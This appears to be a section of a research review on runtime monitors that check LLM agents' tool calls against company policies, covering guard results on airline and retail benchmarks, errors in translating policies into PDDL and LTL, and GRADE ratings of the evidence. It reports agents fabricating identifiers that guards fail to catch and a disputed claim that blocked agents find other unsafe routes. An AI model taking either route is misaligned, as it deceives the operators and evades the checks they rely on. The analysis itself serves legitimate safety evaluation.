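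| Model and domain | Completed, no guard | Completed safely, no guard | Completed, with guard | Completed safely, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rates of safe completion to agents finding other unsafe routes after being blocked. The table doesn't support this, because safe completion was at least as rare when nothing blocked the agent. The guard had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. They succeeded in 18.7% of runs where the guard rejected something but no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither a rejection nor an error.

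The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in retail, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. In 93.7% of that model's retail runs, the checking program found identifiers that the agent had made up or that the program could not trace to retrieved data. The rule about three rejections can't explain this, since it took effect in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a guard. The guard must have accepted most of the calls that the program later counted as violations. The 94% therefore probably covers only the kinds of violation that the guard could recognise.

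Agents with a guard used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one, although that count includes a separate planning step. A temporal monitor avoids much of this extra computation because it doesn't need a language model to check each call.

Blocking worked better on the same benchmark with Agent-C, which roughly doubled the share of tasks that Qwen3-32B completed within the rules. The two studies used different models and counted violations differently, so we can't tell exactly why their results differ. But Agent-C checks exact data from earlier calls, which Sah and colleagues recommend for catching made-up identifiers.

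### Formulas that parse but mean something else

A monitor can also fail because its rule is wrong. Companies write their policies in English, and Dantas and colleagues consider translating them into formal language the main bottleneck. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of machine translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning.

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave language models English descriptions of three kinds of toy planning problem: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The models had to write the starting state and the goal in PDDL. The researchers then checked whether software could read the result, whether it had a solution, and whether it described the same problem as the correct version.

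The last test turned each problem into a graph of objects and facts, added any facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the two graphs matched, because people can write the same goal in many ways. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were readable and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. In most cases, a planner would have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B after further training on such translations.

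Some of the errors counted in the totals were minor. The models often added object types that the given version of the problem did not use, probably because they had seen other versions in training. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. PDDL problems also differ from a monitor's rules because they list every object and fact in a scene, often more than 40 of them, while the refund rule has two propositions.

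Dantas and colleagues cite NL2Spec, a 2023 tool that correctly translated between 44.4% and 86.1% of requirements into LTL, depending on how it resolved ambiguities. More recent models have done well on narrower tests, including the small reward machines that Gemma-4-31B wrote and the retail policy that Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated for Agent-C. The older figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would get a company's rules wrong. They do show that a formula can pass every automatic check of its form and still mean the wrong thing, and a monitor using that formula will enforce the wrong rule.

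### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate evidence. Seven received the lowest grade, Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The other two received Moderate, one grade below High.

Each claim starts at High and loses a level for each kind of weakness, such as a narrow setting or a single study. The claim about blocked actions and safe completion lost three levels because it rests on one study of one benchmark, with no confidence intervals for the main figures. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, so a stricter grader would have rated the two Moderate claims lower. Those claims are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that language models usually write LTL with correct syntax, and neither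 concerns monitors.

The review has weaknesses of its own. One person selected the studies. In September 2026, the team repeated the search and three of them screened the results. They agreed on most papers but found 11 relevant ones that the review had left out. They also judged three of the included papers, all on translating English into temporal logic, to be outside the review's scope.

The claim that monitors can achieve 100% conformance in limited domains also received a rating of Very Low. Agent-C's figure rests on a proof, so the main uncertainty about it is whether the results would hold at companies whose rules and records are less tidy than a benchmark's.
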